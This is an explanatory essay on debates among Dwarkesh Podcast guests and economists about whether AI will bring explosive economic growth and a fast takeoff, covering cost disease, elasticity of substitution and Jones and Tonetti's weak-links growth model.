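# Arguments against explosive AI growth and fast takeoff on the Dwarkesh Podcast

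## The growth forecasts in dispute and the guests who disputed them

On the *Dwarkesh Podcast*, Dwarkesh Patel interviews AI researchers, economists and historians at length. Several of his guests expect artificial intelligence to start improving itself within a few years and to multiply world economic output soon afterwards. Other guests have disputed that forecast, most fully in two 2025 episodes, one with the economist Tyler Cowen and one with the forecasters Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu.

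Patel began the Cowen interview by asking why AI will not bring "explosive economic growth, 20% plus". Cowen replied that such growth is very hard to achieve for any reason, and later guessed that AI would add about half a percentage point to annual growth. Erdil and Besiroglu, by contrast, told Patel they expect growth above 30 percent a year, but only after AI can take over whole jobs, which Erdil puts around 2045.

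### Growth rates and what produces them

A growth rate is easiest to understand as a doubling time. An economy that grows 2 percent a year doubles in about 35 years. At 5 percent it doubles in 14 years, at 20 percent in just under 4, and at 30 percent in 2.6. (The formula is ln 2 ÷ ln(1 + g), where g is the annual rate.) After ten years, an economy growing 2 percent a year is about a fifth larger, while one growing 30 percent a year is almost fourteen times its original size.

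Cowen's extra half point of growth looks small on this scale. Raising growth from 2 to 2.5 percent shortens the doubling time from 35 years to 28, and after 30 to 40 years the economy is 16 to 22 percent larger than it would be at 2 percent. Cowen told Patel that this would transform the entire world, which is a strong claim for a gain of about a fifth in output. He seems to have been thinking of specific changes, such as a drug arriving in ten years instead of twenty, which national accounts measure poorly.

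Explosive growth means output growing at least 20 to 30 percent a year, depending on the definition, compared with about 2 to 3 percent today. Patel used a 20 percent threshold in his conversation with Cowen and 30 percent with Erdil and Besiroglu. Davidson's *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (2021) defines it as annual growth of more than 30 percent in gross world product, the combined output of all countries. Besiroglu, who debated the economist Matt Clancy in Asterisk's *The Great Inflection?*, also required the growth to last at least a decade. He gave that outcome a 65 percent chance once AI automates the vast majority of human tasks. Clancy gave it a 10 to 20 percent chance, mostly at the low end of the explosive range.

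Economists usually break growth into its sources with a short equation:

Y = A × K^α × L^(1−α)

Y is output, K is capital (machines, buildings, computers) and L is labour. A is total factor productivity, the part of output that the quantities of labour and capital do not explain; economists usually read it as technology and organisation. The exponent α is capital's share of income, around one third in rich countries. Output grows at roughly the growth rate of A, plus α times that of K, plus (1−α) times that of L. If α is one third and the workforce grows 0.5 percent a year, capital 2 percent and total factor productivity 1 percent, output grows 2 percent.

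For output to grow 30 percent a year with a constant workforce, total factor productivity would have to rise about 20 percent a year, twenty times its pace in the example above. This is because capital grows about as fast as output in the long run, so output growth equals total factor productivity growth divided by (1−α), or one and a half times total factor productivity growth.

Most forecasts of explosive growth also rely on growth in labour, L. If an AI system can do a worker's job, a firm can add labour by buying computers, and labour then grows as fast as the economy can build machines. Doubling capital and labour together doubles output even if technology, A, stays the same. Davidson points out that for most of the last 10,000 years labour, capital and technology all increased as output rose, and world growth accelerated greatly. The link between output and population later broke, as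 richer families began to have fewer children. AI that could stand in for workers would let labour rise with output again.

### Three claims that people run together

The same people often make three separate claims: that AI will soon match human workers, that advances in AI will speed up AI research, and that the economy will grow explosively.

The claim about human workers concerns artificial general intelligence, or AGI, a term that people define in many ways. Patel's working test is the drop-in remote worker, an AI that can do everything a person working remotely can do. The predicted date depends on how strict the test is. When Patel requested a forecast, Besiroglu asked whether the AI had to do most remote tasks or all of them. Erdil's answer of 2045 was for an AI that could do "literally everything".

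The claim about AI research is that of an intelligence explosion, a feedback loop in which AI systems improve AI research, which yields better AI systems, at an accelerating rate. Carl Shulman, a researcher who has influenced much of the thinking on the subject, explained the mechanism to Patel in *Carl Shulman (Pt 1)* using the history of computer chips. Over one period, computing power per dollar rose a million-fold, while the research effort behind that progress rose 18-fold. A million-fold increase is about 20 doublings and an 18-fold increase is just over 4, so each doubling of effort produced between four and five doublings of computing power. If the researchers were AI programs running on those chips, each doubling of computing power would also double the research staff, and the next doubling would come sooner.

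Shulman expects software to lead the process because a better algorithm can run immediately on every existing chip, whereas a better chip design helps only chips made afterwards. If better algorithms alone drive the loop while the stock of chips stays roughly fixed, the result is a software-only intelligence explosion. Shulman estimates that the efficiency of AI software was doubling about every eight months in 2023, and that AI help could cut that to four months, then two, then about one. The result would be a fast takeoff, in which AI goes from roughly human-level to vastly more capable within months or a few years.

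Neither of these claims settles whether the economy will grow explosively. An AI might match a remote worker while scarce chips and slow experiments still held back research. AI might rapidly speed up its own research inside a few data centres while hospitals, building sites and ministries changed little. And the economy might grow explosively without any such speed-up in research, if firms automated enormous amounts of ordinary work. Erdil and Besiroglu expect something close to this last case. Besiroglu told Patel that "intelligence explosion" is about as useful a name as "horsepower explosion" would be for the Industrial Revolution, which also depended on changes in farming, transport, law, finance and cities.

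### The guests and their episodes

Cowen is an economist at George Mason University. He co-created the economics blog Marginal Revolution and wrote *The Great Stagnation* and *Average Is Over*, as Lex Fridman said in his podcast's *Tyler Cowen* episode. Patel's fourth interview with him was in front of an audience at the Progress Conference 2024, which the Roots of Progress Institute organised for people who study how technology and institutions raise living standards. The hour-long recording, the Dwarkesh Podcast's *Tyler Cowen* (2025), came out on 9 January 2025 with the subtitle "the #1 bottleneck to AI progress is humans".

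Cowen told Patel that he found OpenAI's reasoning model o1 very impressive, and that he would not be shocked if an AI model regularly beat human experts on economics questions in less than three years. He said that most economists are "asleep" to the promise of strong AI and that he trusts the AI experts on that point. But he thinks the AI experts are basically wrong about how fast a new technology spreads, and there he trusts the people who study the matter. Cowen (2025) set out his argument on 3 February in *Why I think AI take-off is relatively slow*, starting with cost disease, the tendency of slow-improving sectors to take up a growing share of the economy.

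Besiroglu was doing graduate research in economics at Cambridge when he met Erdil, then a computer science undergraduate in Ankara, on a chat server for the forecasting website Metaculus. Besiroglu told Patel that Erdil knew more about economic growth and its history than almost any of his fellow students at Cambridge. Besiroglu then did research at MIT, grew tired of the bureaucracy there, and in 2022 co-founded Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects data on AI and forecasts its progress. He later hired Erdil.

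Their episode, the Dwarkesh Podcast's *AGI is Still 30 Years Away* (2025), came out on 17 April 2025 and runs for more than three hours. The title doesn't quite match Erdil's forecast of 2045, which was twenty years away. The day the episode came out, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), in *Mechanize, Inc*, announced a start-up that builds simulated workplaces where AI systems can learn to do people's jobs. Patel, an investor in the company, introduced the two guests as having previously run Epoch AI, but Dyos (2025), in *A tech founder is getting skewered online after announcing his startup aims*, reported that both would stay there for "another month or so".

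The founders of Mechanize have a commercial reason to believe in a very large market. Barnett and colleagues estimate the world's annual wage bill at around $60 trillion and expect most of the value of AI to come from automating ordinary labour, with less coming from "geniuses in a data center". Their forecast that full success is two decades away is harder to explain as salesmanship, because few start-ups advertise such a long wait.

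Shulman and two later guests took the other side of the dispute. Shulman advised Open Philanthropy, a large funder of work on AI risk, and held a research post at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute when the podcast released his interview on 14 June 2023. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, and Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024 and now directs the AI Futures Project, discussed their month-by-month scenario, *AI 2027*, with Patel in *2027 Intelligence Explosion*. That episode came out on 3 April 2025, two weeks before the one with Erdil and Besiroglu. In the scenario, AGI arrives in 2027, and superintelligence, meaning AI better than the best humans at everything, possibly arrives in 2028. About a year after the superintelligences start trying to get robots, factories produce a million of them a month.

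| Guests | Is human-level AI near? | Will AI research feed on itself? | Will growth be explosive? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tyler Cowen | Largely yes: models may beat expert economists within three years | Doubtful, because of diminishing returns | No: about half a percentage point a year extra |
| Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu | No: around 2045, or some years sooner for Besiroglu | Not from software alone; more plausible if hardware and data grow too | Yes: above 30 percent a year, after AI can replace workers |
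| Carl Shulman | Possibly; his argument does not rest on a date | Yes, with software first | Yes: robot industry doubling within months |
| Scott Alexander and Daniel Kokotajlo | Yes: 2027 | Yes, from 2027 | Yes in effect: robots building factories and more robots |

The table shows why Cowen's doubts can't simply be combined with those of Erdil and Besiroglu. Cowen accepts much of what the fast-takeoff guests believe about AI but rejects what they believe about the economy. Erdil and Besiroglu do nearly the reverse. Someone who combined Cowen's view of how soon AI will be strong with Erdil's view of what strong AI does to output would expect explosive growth fairly soon, a forecast all three men reject. The two views don't combine exactly, however, because what Cowen counts as strong AI may not meet Erdil's strict test.

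### Where the published forecasts fall

Forecasts outside the podcast vary just as widely. AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026) gives forecasts ranging from 0.1 to 30 percentage points of extra annual growth over the next decade. By 2035, the lowest and highest differ by nearly a quadrillion dollars.

*Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (2025), by the economist Tom Cunningham, lists the main estimates of how much AI would add to annual growth. There are fourteen, dated from March 2023 to September 2025. Twelve are below 3 percentage points, and the other two are 18 and 30.

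Daron Acemoglu's 2024 estimate is the lowest, with total factor productivity rising by no more than 0.71 percent over ten years, or 0.07 percent a year. He assumed that AI can affect 20 percent of tasks in the US economy, that firms will find it profitable to automate 23 percent of those within the decade (4.6 percent of all tasks), and that automating a task saves 27 percent of its labour cost. He then adjusted for labour's share of total cost. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel used the same kind of formula with their own reading of the evidence and got 0.68 percentage points a year, about ten times as much. Goldman Sachs expects 1.5 points a year. Martin Baily, Erik Brynjolfsson and Anton Korinek reach about 2.8 points in their most optimistic case, where more productive office work adds 18 percent to output over ten years and faster innovation adds another point a year.

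Korinek and Donghyun Suh estimated that if machines could do every task within 20 years, growth would reach about 18 percent a year and wages would fall by about 85 percent. The 30 percent figure comes from GATE, a model that Erdil, Besiroglu and others built at Epoch AI, in which spending on computing automates more and more tasks. Both figures are much larger than Acemoglu's, partly because he was answering a different question. He counts the tasks that AI can take over in the next decade and adds up the savings, while Korinek and Suh assume that AI takes over every task.

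The figures are not strictly comparable either. Cunningham's single column mixes total factor productivity, output per worker and, for GATE, gross world product, and several estimates cover only Europe. Aghion and Bunel multiply a gain in total factor productivity by about 1.5 to get the gain in output per worker, the same factor that the growth equation gives when capital's share is one third. With that conversion, Acemoglu's 0.07 becomes roughly 0.1. Cunningham also enters the 18 and 30 as additions to growth, though they are total growth rates. None of these corrections is large enough to close the gap.

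Cowen's half-point estimate is in the middle of the lower group. Four of the twelve estimates are wholly below it, four are above it, and four are ranges that include it. He is not an outlier among economists, though he may be one among Patel's guests. Erdil does not hold the view that the top entry suggests. Cunningham quotes him as saying that he does not personally predict average US growth of 30 percent over the next ten years, and that his timelines for such growth are longer.

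The dispute does not simply divide AI insiders from economists. The 18 percent figure comes from Korinek, who is an economist, and a 2026 survey found the same typical forecast in both groups. The working paper *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* compares academic economists, employees of AI companies, policy researchers who work on AI, highly accurate forecasters and the general public. The median respondent in every group forecast US growth of 2.5 percent a year, against the 2.0 percent that official and private forecasters typically expect in the medium run. The difference matches Cowen's half point. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's summary, economists give a 14 percent chance to exceptionally rapid AI progress, which they think could bring major increases in growth and wealth inequality.

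## Cost disease: how slow sectors can hold back growth

When Patel asked why AI would not bring explosive growth, Cowen began with cost disease, also called the Baumol effect. William Baumol and William Bowen described it in the 1960s while studying why theatres and orchestras were always short of money. A Beethoven string quartet still needs four players and takes about as long to perform as it did in the 1820s. Factory workers now make many times more in an hour than they did then, and their pay has risen with their output. Musicians' pay has had to rise too, since otherwise few people would become musicians. A concert therefore costs far more than it once did relative to manufactured goods such as shoes and clocks.

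Suppose that one hour of work makes a shirt, another hour provides a concert seat, and people always want equal numbers of both. A shirt and a seat together take two hours. If shirt-makers double their speed, the pair takes an hour and a half, and output per hour rises by a third. A second doubling adds 20 percent, and a third adds 11 percent. However fast the shirt-makers become, the concert seat still takes an hour, so output per hour can never more than double. Meanwhile, concerts' share of spending rises from half towards 100 percent.

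### How much of the economy is slow

Cowen applied this to the United States. He told Patel that government consumption is about 18 percent of the economy, health care almost 20 percent and education 6 or 7 percent. Adding nonprofits, whose share he wasn't sure of, brought his total to half the economy. He expects these sectors to use AI badly and survive anyway. Unlike private firms, ministries and school districts mostly don't lose their customers when they ignore a better technology. Cowen guessed that replacing such institutions would take about 30 years. He thought less regulated sectors would change quickly, giving the whole economy a modest boost, far short of 40 percent growth a year.

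Cowen said his numbers were guesses, and individually they are good ones. Health spending was 17.6 percent of gross domestic product (GDP, the value of everything the country produces in a year) in 2023, according to the federal Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services. Government consumption and investment together are about 17 percent of GDP in the national accounts, or about 14 percent without investment. Education costs roughly 6 percent, and nonprofits produce a little over 5 percent.

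These categories overlap. Government consumption already includes public schools, veterans' hospitals and much of the cost of state universities. Private hospitals and universities make up most of the nonprofit sector. Medicare overlaps less than one might expect, because the national accounts treat it as household spending. Counting each dollar once leaves roughly 35 to 40 percent of the economy, which is still a large share.

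Even if slow sectors made up half the economy, Cowen's conclusion would need a further step. If that half stood still while the other half grew 40 percent in a year, the whole economy would grow 20 percent, which meets the threshold in Patel's question. Growth would slow afterwards only if the fast half got cheaper and its share of spending shrank, so that its gains added less and less to overall growth. How quickly that happens depends on how easily people can replace goods from slow sectors with goods from fast ones.

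### Patel's barbershops and Cowen's wider claim

Patel objected that AI removes the cause of cost disease. Barbers' wages rise because barbers are scarce and could take better-paid jobs elsewhere. If AI can supply workers, he said, every barbershop and restaurant can have a thousand times as many, and wages wouldn't have to push up the price of a haircut.

This is a good objection to the narrow version of the argument. In Baumol and Bowen's account, a sector is slow because it needs human labour that nothing can replace. AI that could replace that labour would turn haircuts into a fast sector. But a drop-in remote worker can't cut hair, so the objection also depends on capable robots and on customers who accept them.

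Cowen replied that cost disease is one instance of a more general problem. If production uses five inputs and one of them, intelligence, suddenly becomes plentiful, the other four become "a lot more binding", in his words, and each further unit of intelligence is worth less. The scarce input could be energy or a regulator's permission as well as the barber's labor.

Patel's objection doesn't refute Cowen's wider claim, but that claim is harder to test than Baumol's. Baumol identified human time as the slow input and explained why it is slow, whereas Cowen's inputs could be anything, including some that abundant intelligence would help to expand. An input limits growth for long only if AI and the machines it designs can't produce more of it or find a way around it.

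### The elasticity of substitution

Economists measure how hard an input is to replace with the elasticity of substitution. Suppose one input becomes 1 percent cheaper relative to another. The elasticity is the percentage by which users then raise the ratio of the cheaper input to the dearer one. With an elasticity above 1, users switch so readily that the cheaper input takes a growing share of spending. At exactly 1 the shares stay fixed. Below 1, users buy a bit more of the cheaper input but spend less on it overall, and the scarce input takes over the budget. Cost disease occurs in this last case. (In the example with shirts and concerts, people never switched at all, so the elasticity was zero.)

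An economy with two equally important tasks and an elasticity of 0.5 shows what this means for growth. Its output is

Y = 2 ÷ (1/X₁ + 1/X₂)

where X₁ and X₂ are the amounts of each task done. Let half the workers do each task and set both amounts to 1, so that output is 1 as well. Now let AI do the first task. With ten times as much of it, output is 1.82. With a hundred times as much, output is 1.98, and if the first task becomes free and unlimited, output reaches 2 and stops.

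That result assumes the workers on the automated task stop working. If they all move to the other task, X₂ doubles and output reaches 4. Whether this counts as explosive growth depends on how long the change takes.

| Time the change takes | Workers stay put: output doubles | Workers all move: output quadruples |
|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 15 percent a year | 32 percent a year |
| 10 years | 7 percent a year | 15 percent a year |
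| 30 years | 2.3 percent a year | 4.7 percent a year |

These rates come on top of ordinary growth and end when the change is complete. Even the best case is below the 20 percent in Patel's question if the change takes ten years, and under 5 percent if it takes the 30 years that Cowen allows.

The example supports Cowen's doubts about explosive growth, but its extra 4.7 percent a year is more than nine times the extra half point he forecasts. To add half a point a year over 30 years, AI would have to make only about 7 percent of all work free. So cost disease explains only part of Cowen's pessimism, and most of it must come from his belief that institutions will adopt AI slowly.

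The result also depends heavily on the numbers assumed. When a share of the work becomes free and all the displaced workers move to the rest, output rises by a factor of (1/R)^(1/(1−σ)), where R is the share of work that remains and σ is the elasticity. If R is 0.38, roughly the share in Cowen's sectors after removing double counting, output rises about sevenfold. Spread over ten years, that is growth of 21 percent a year, just above Patel's threshold. Over thirty years, it is 6.7 percent a year. The elasticity matters even more. With half the work remaining, output rises 2.7-fold if σ is 0.3 and 32-fold if σ is 0.8.

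### What Erdil and Besiroglu ask of the argument

Erdil and Besiroglu replied to this kind of objection in their own interview with Patel. They consider it qualitative until someone specifies the slow sectors, their shares of the economy and the elasticity. The arithmetic above supports this point, since growth with bottlenecks can be 3 percent or 40 percent a year, depending on those numbers.

They also brought up the O-ring model, which the economist Michael Kremer published in 1993 and named after the seal that failed on the space shuttle Challenger. In this model, output is the product of many inputs. People often cite it as a reason to expect bottlenecks, because output is zero if any input is zero. Erdil and Besiroglu pointed out that the model allows too much growth to support Cowen's view. When inputs multiply, doubling one of them doubles output even if the others stay the same.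 This corresponds to an elasticity of 1, where a single unlimited input is enough for unlimited output, unlike in the two-task example, where output has a ceiling.

I would add one qualification on Cowen's behalf.

In Kremer's original version, each input is the probability that a worker does a step without a mistake, so it can't exceed 1. If a product takes 20 steps and each goes right 95 percent of the time, 36 percent of the products have no mistakes. If machines did ten of the steps perfectly, that share would rise to 60 percent. That is a large gain, but those ten steps can't be improved any further. The model allows unlimited growth only if its inputs are quantities that can keep rising.

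Erdil and Besiroglu had already studied the bottleneck problem in *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), which simulated economies where full automation eventually multiplies output a hundredfold. The harder it was to replace one task with another, the later the growth arrived, because the tasks not yet automated held back output. Erdil and Besiroglu counted slow automation among the more compelling reasons to doubt explosive growth, but judged that bottlenecks were unlikely to prevent it.

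The formula above shows the same delay. Suppose the elasticity is 0.5 and machines take over 1 percent of all tasks each year, doing them for free. This adds about 2 percentage points to annual growth at the start and 4 points when half the tasks are automated. The boost reaches 20 points only after 90 years, when a tenth of the tasks remain. Growth during the first half of the process would give little sign of the later acceleration.

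### Jones and Tonetti's weak links

Cowen, who knew the earlier work of the Stanford economist Charles Jones, told Patel that Jones was not predicting very rapid growth. Jones and his Stanford colleague Christopher Tonetti have since tried to quantify the cost disease argument in *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026). They estimate how much automation has contributed to American growth since 1950 and use the result to simulate the future. After several drafts, the National Bureau of Economic Research issued the paper as a working paper on 23 November 2026.

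It builds on an older model from *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, in which Aghion, Jones and Jones treated AI as the latest stage in two centuries of automation. They argued that bottlenecks may restrain growth, but that growth could still explode if AI fully automated the production of both goods and ideas.

In the draft of 29 March 2026, Jones and Tonetti describe the economy as a large set of tasks, all essential. Either machines or people can do each task, and firms choose whichever is cheaper. The elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.3, lower than in the two-task example, so the tasks that people still do, which Jones and Tonetti call weak links, hold back the rest.

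When a firm replaces a worker with a machine, the switch itself adds nothing to productivity, because the firm switches when the two cost the same. Productivity rises afterwards because the machine keeps improving, while the worker would have improved very little.

Two thought experiments show how much weak links could limit growth. In the first, AI does everything that software does now, in unlimited amounts and at no cost. Software accounts for about 2 percent of US GDP, so GDP would rise by less than 1 percent with an elasticity of 0.3, and by 2 percent with 0.5. In the second, AI does half of all paid work on the same terms, which is roughly everything a remote worker can do. Labour receives about two thirds of GDP, so this work makes up a third of the economy. GDP would rise by less than a fifth with an elasticity of 0.3, but would more than triple with 0.75.

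These gains are calculated with everyone else staying in their current jobs, like the doubling in the two-task example. If the displaced half of the workforce moved into the remaining jobs, the same formula with an elasticity of 0.3 gives a gain of nearly 50 percent. That is a big increase in national income, but far less than the fourteenfold rise that ten years of 30 percent growth would bring.

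Jones and Tonetti base their elasticity of 0.3 between tasks mostly on estimates of how easily capital replaces labour, which are almost always below 1. A survey of that literature by Gechert and others arrives at 0.3, and two recent studies find values between 0.4 and 0.7. These estimates should be higher than the elasticity between tasks, because firms can also automate new tasks when machines get cheaper. Jones and Tonetti also look at computers. A chip today has 50 million times more transistors than one from the 1970s, yet the share of US business income that goes to the owners of computers fell from about 4.3 percent around 2000 to 3.0 percent. An elasticity below 1 predicts this kind of fall.

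### Measuring past automation

To apply the model, Jones and Tonetti needed to know what share of tasks machines had taken over in each decade. No statistical agency collects this data, so they had ChatGPT's Deep Research tool list a hundred or more essential tasks for a sector and estimate how far machines had taken over each one in years such as 1957 and 1967. By this measure, machines did about a third of the tasks in American private business in 1950 and 81 percent in 2023. In a typical year, machines took over about 1.7 percent of the tasks that people were still doing. In the computer industry, the rate was 4.2 percent.

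From these rates and official productivity figures, the authors calculate that machines improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people did at theirs. In the computer industry, the gap was 9.5 points. They also estimate that if no more tasks had switched to machines after 1950, private business would have lost 87 percent of its growth in total factor productivity. The existing machines would have kept improving, but the tasks left to people would have held back the rest.

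The ChatGPT step is the obvious problem, and Jones and Tonetti called it the key weak link in their results in their January draft. When they halve the automation rate in the March draft, the minimum gap between machines and people in private business falls from 3.6 points to 0.1. Their estimates of automation's past contribution have also changed. In the January draft, stopping automation in 1950 eliminated essentially all productivity growth. A summary of their February talk, Markus' Academy's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), attributes around half of past economic growth to automation, though that figure may be calculated differently.

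### Slow paths and explosive paths

Jones and Tonetti's model of future growth includes a feedback loop. A fixed share of output pays for research, research improves machines much faster than it improves people, and better machines take over more tasks, including tasks in research. They run the model with two rates of machine improvement. In the slower case, machines throughout the economy keep improving at the rate seen in private business since 1950. In the faster case, they improve as fast as machines have in the computer industry, an assumption Jones later called "Moore's Law Everywhere", after the steady doubling of the number of transistors on a chip. Jones (2026) gives updated figures for both cases in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, slides for a talk on 1 May.

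| Path and version | Growth at the start (2020) | Growth later | Income per person, compared with steady growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past trends, March draft | 2.0 percent | 2.5 percent by 2075 | 13 percent higher in 2060 |
| Past trends, May slides | 2.0 percent | 3.0 percent by about 2080 | 15 percent higher in 2060 |
| Computer speed, March draft | 4.2 percent | nearly 10 percent by 2040 | 2.4 times as high in 2040 |
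| Computer speed, May slides | 4.7 percent | 13 percent by 2040 | 3.2 times as high in 2040 |

The path based on past trends is close to Cowen's forecast, though a little lower for most of the century. But on the computer-speed path in the March draft, income becomes infinite before 2060 unless people always have to do some of the essential tasks. Infinite income is impossible; it means the model breaks down because growth keeps accelerating.

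The fast path starts in 2020 with growth above 4 percent and passes 6 percent by 2030. The US economy has been growing at 2 to 3 percent a year, so the path is already too high as a forecast. It is more useful for showing how much faster growth would be if every machine improved like a computer, and how long an explosion could still take. In a version of the model without the full dynamics, income would become infinite after 23 years. In the simulation it takes about 40 years, and the authors attribute the delay to weak links.

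Whether growth eventually explodes depends on a single number, which Jones and Tonetti call Φ (phi). It measures how strongly growth feeds on itself. Below 1, growth settles at a steady rate. Above 1, it keeps accelerating. They give a rough formula for it:

Φ ≈ (h + x ÷ (1−σ)) ÷ g

Here h is how fast people get better at their tasks (an assumed 0.5 percent a year), x is the share of remaining human tasks that machines take over each year, σ is the elasticity and g is current output growth, about 3 percent. With the historical x of 1.7 percent, Φ is about 1, or 0.95 in the full calculation. With an x of 4 percent, as in computers, Φ is about 2.

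So past automation puts the economy almost exactly on the boundary. An x of 1.75 percent would cross it, and raising the elasticity alone from 0.3 to 0.5 would cross it easily, with Φ at 1.3. Because of the way x was measured, nobody can say which side the US economy is on. This matters less for the next few decades than it might seem, because growth near the boundary accelerates very slowly either way. At a Φ of 0.95, the model's economy eventually grows 19 percent a year, but it takes a very long time to get there.

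The paths also differ in what they assume about the last few tasks. Jones and Tonetti suggest that people may keep doing some tasks for decades, such as helping a patient with dementia through a confused night, rewiring a renovated building or running a kindergarten class. If people must always do 3 percent of tasks, growth speeds up for a while and then falls to 0.5 percent a year, the rate at which people improve. If machines can do every task by some finite date, growth explodes. We can't tell from historical data which case is right, and on the path based on past trends the two look the same for the first 75 years.

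### Objections to the slow path

*Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey 2026) argues that much of the disagreement between economists and AI researchers comes down to weak links, using Jones and Tonetti's paper as the example. People who expect fast growth mostly accept the model but dispute its inputs. *weak links and limits to economic growth* (Bayesian Investor 2026), a blog post written after hearing Jones speak, objects that Jones and Tonetti assume a fixed set of tasks and extend a century-old trend, with data that end between 2017 and 2023. The post argues that AI broke the trend about a decade ago, when systems began to carry what they learned from one task to another, but too late for the effect to show up in those data.

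The blogger expects robots to do general physical work as well as a typical person by around 2030, and growth of at least 30 percent by 2040. On that view, the elasticity stops mattering once human labour is no longer what holds back growth, and limits such as energy take over. The blogger thinks Jones's model would produce much the same forecast under these assumptions. That seems right, so both sides can use the same equations and disagree mainly about when machines will be able to do physical work such as rewiring a house.

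Jones and Tonetti defend their assumption of a fixed set of tasks by treating a new technology as a new way to do an old task, so a satellite-guided tractor is one more way to till the soil. They also tried a version in which people invent new kinds of goods that need new tasks, and say it gives many of the same predictions. Their assumption that a century of automation is a guide to AI is harder to defend, and they drop it in their second simulation.

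Using a rival model, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) reach a faster result in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* They find that fully automating software research, along with only 5 percent of tasks elsewhere, produces a singularity (growth that becomes infinite at a finite date) within six years. In their model, bottlenecks don't prevent this if automation advances fast enough. The result depends heavily on how well AI can speed up AI research, which is a separate dispute.

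In *AI and Our Economic Future*, an essay in the *Journal of Economic Perspectives*, Jones (2026) notes that US income per person has grown about 2 percent a year for 150 years, through the arrival of electricity, computers and the internet. He thinks it distinctly possible that AI will break this pattern, and that annual growth could pass 5 percent if machines eventually took over nearly all the weak links, but he expects that to take decades. In his slides, he points out that self-driving cars are still spreading more than twenty years after the US defence research agency's 2005 race for driverless vehicles. He also recalls that Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said in 2016 that hospitals should stop training radiologists. There are more radiologists now, and they earn more, because reading scans is only one part of their job.

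Jones now works for an AI company. According to the author's note reproduced in *AI与我们的经济未来* (Jones, 2026), a Chinese translation of the essay, Anthropic approached him when the essay was already in proof. He has been on leave from Stanford and the NBER as a paid Anthropic employee since 30 June 2026. The essay, the March draft and the May slides came before that date, and the November version of the paper came after it. The slow path Jones describes contrasts with the forecast of Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who has said that AI could push growth to 10 or 15 percent a year. Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, consider that extremely unlikely within 10 to 15 years.

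## Whether more intelligence means more growth

Cowen's argument about slow sectors rests on his broader claim that each additional unit of intelligence is worth less as other inputs run short. When Patel asked him to name those inputs, Cowen answered "Humans."

Cowen has changed his mind more about how capable AI models will become than about their effects. In a January 2024 interview, quoted in Economist Writing Every Day's *Is the universe legible to intelligence* (2024), he told Patel that he didn't know how much smarter a GPT-7 could get. By the 2025 episode he expected very capable models. But in a more recent keynote, according to a description reproduced in New Savanna's *AI won't unfold in society as fast as the Silicon Valley pundits* (2026), he still expected AI to raise growth only from about 2 percent to about 2.5 because of human bottlenecks.

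### Why extra intelligence might add little

In his written version of the argument, Cowen imagines that AI increases the number of good drug ideas tenfold. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) still has to approve each drug, so he argues that better discovery changes little until the agency approves drugs faster.

The example leaves out the drugs that fail. Roughly nine in ten drugs that enter human trials never reach the market. If AI chose candidates so well that half of them succeeded, the same number of trials would produce five times as many approved drugs, even if the trial requirements stayed the same.

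Cowen also uses a basketball version of the O-ring model. A team's defence may be only as good as its worst defender, because the player he is supposed to guard can keep taking open shots. Cowen thinks people will soon be the worst defenders on teams that combine people and AI. He tells his readers that they aren't smart enough to notice directly how much better OpenAI's o5 will be than its o3, which means much of the extra ability would be wasted.

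Cowen makes an exception for specialised calculations in which the machine doesn't need to work with people. That exception could become large, since firms save money by arranging work so that machines seldom wait for anyone. Joel Hellermark, who runs the AI company Sana, raised this point with him, using call centres as an example. Cowen agreed that call centres will be much more fully automated in less than ten years, but said they are a small part of most economies. He expects progress to be slow and to happen sector by sector.

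His simplest evidence is clean water. He told Patel that most of sub-Saharan Africa lacks a reliable supply, although the intelligence needed to provide one is not scarce. In 2022 only about three in ten people in the region had what the World Health Organization and UNICEF call safely managed drinking water, and engineers have known how to filter and pipe water for well over a century. The obstacles are a lack of money, maintenance and competent utilities.

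This shows that knowledge alone isn't enough, but more knowledge could still help, because a new technology sometimes lets people avoid a failing institution. Mobile phones spread quickly through the same countries, largely because private firms could build networks without first repairing the state telephone companies.

Economists since Thomas Malthus and David Ricardo have argued that scarce inputs limit growth. Malthus warned in 1798 that population would outrun the food supply. Ricardo reasoned two decades later that as farmers moved on to poorer land, rents on good land would rise and profits would fall. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) applies the argument to AI, which it notes will not create more land or natural resources.

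Malthus and Ricardo were right that land is limited, but they underestimated how much people could increase its yield. An acre of American corn now produces about seven times as much as it did in the 1930s. Human attention and consent would hold back AI in the way Cowen expects only if they were harder to economise on than land was.

### What wages reveal about intelligence

Patel pressed Cowen with an argument by Alex Tabarrok, Cowen's co-author on Marginal Revolution. If one in a thousand of America's 164 million workers is a genius, the country has only 164,000 geniuses across all its industries. Patel asked whether having a thousand times as many would really make no difference.

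Cowen disagreed with Tabarrok's post, saying that the effect of IQ on wages is "amazingly low". In his view, very successful people score nine out of ten in eight or nine areas and 11.5 in one, and are highly determined. The scarce thing is this whole combination, of which IQ is one part.

Labour economics supports part of this. Tarmo Strenze's 2007 review of long-running studies found a correlation of about 0.2 between intelligence and income, so intelligence test scores account for only 4 or 5 percent of the variation in what people earn. Castex and Dechter (2014) found that cognitive skills had a 30 to 50 percent larger effect on American wages in the 1980s than in the 2000s. In a 2023 study of 59,000 Swedish men by Keuschnigg and colleagues, ability rose with pay up to about €60,000 a year and then levelled off, which fits Cowen's account of the very successful.

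But "insignificant" is too strong for ordinary jobs. Hanushek and colleagues (2015) found that, across 22 countries, workers who scored one standard deviation higher in numeracy, equivalent to 15 points on an IQ scale, earned about 18 percent more on average. In the United States, they earned 28 percent more.

The larger problem with Cowen's use of wages is that they reflect what a worker is worth to an employer, while most of the benefit of a new idea goes to other people. The economist William Nordhaus estimated in 2004 that innovators keep only about 2 percent of the value their innovations create. If intelligent people contribute mainly through ideas, their pay will understate how much they add to growth.

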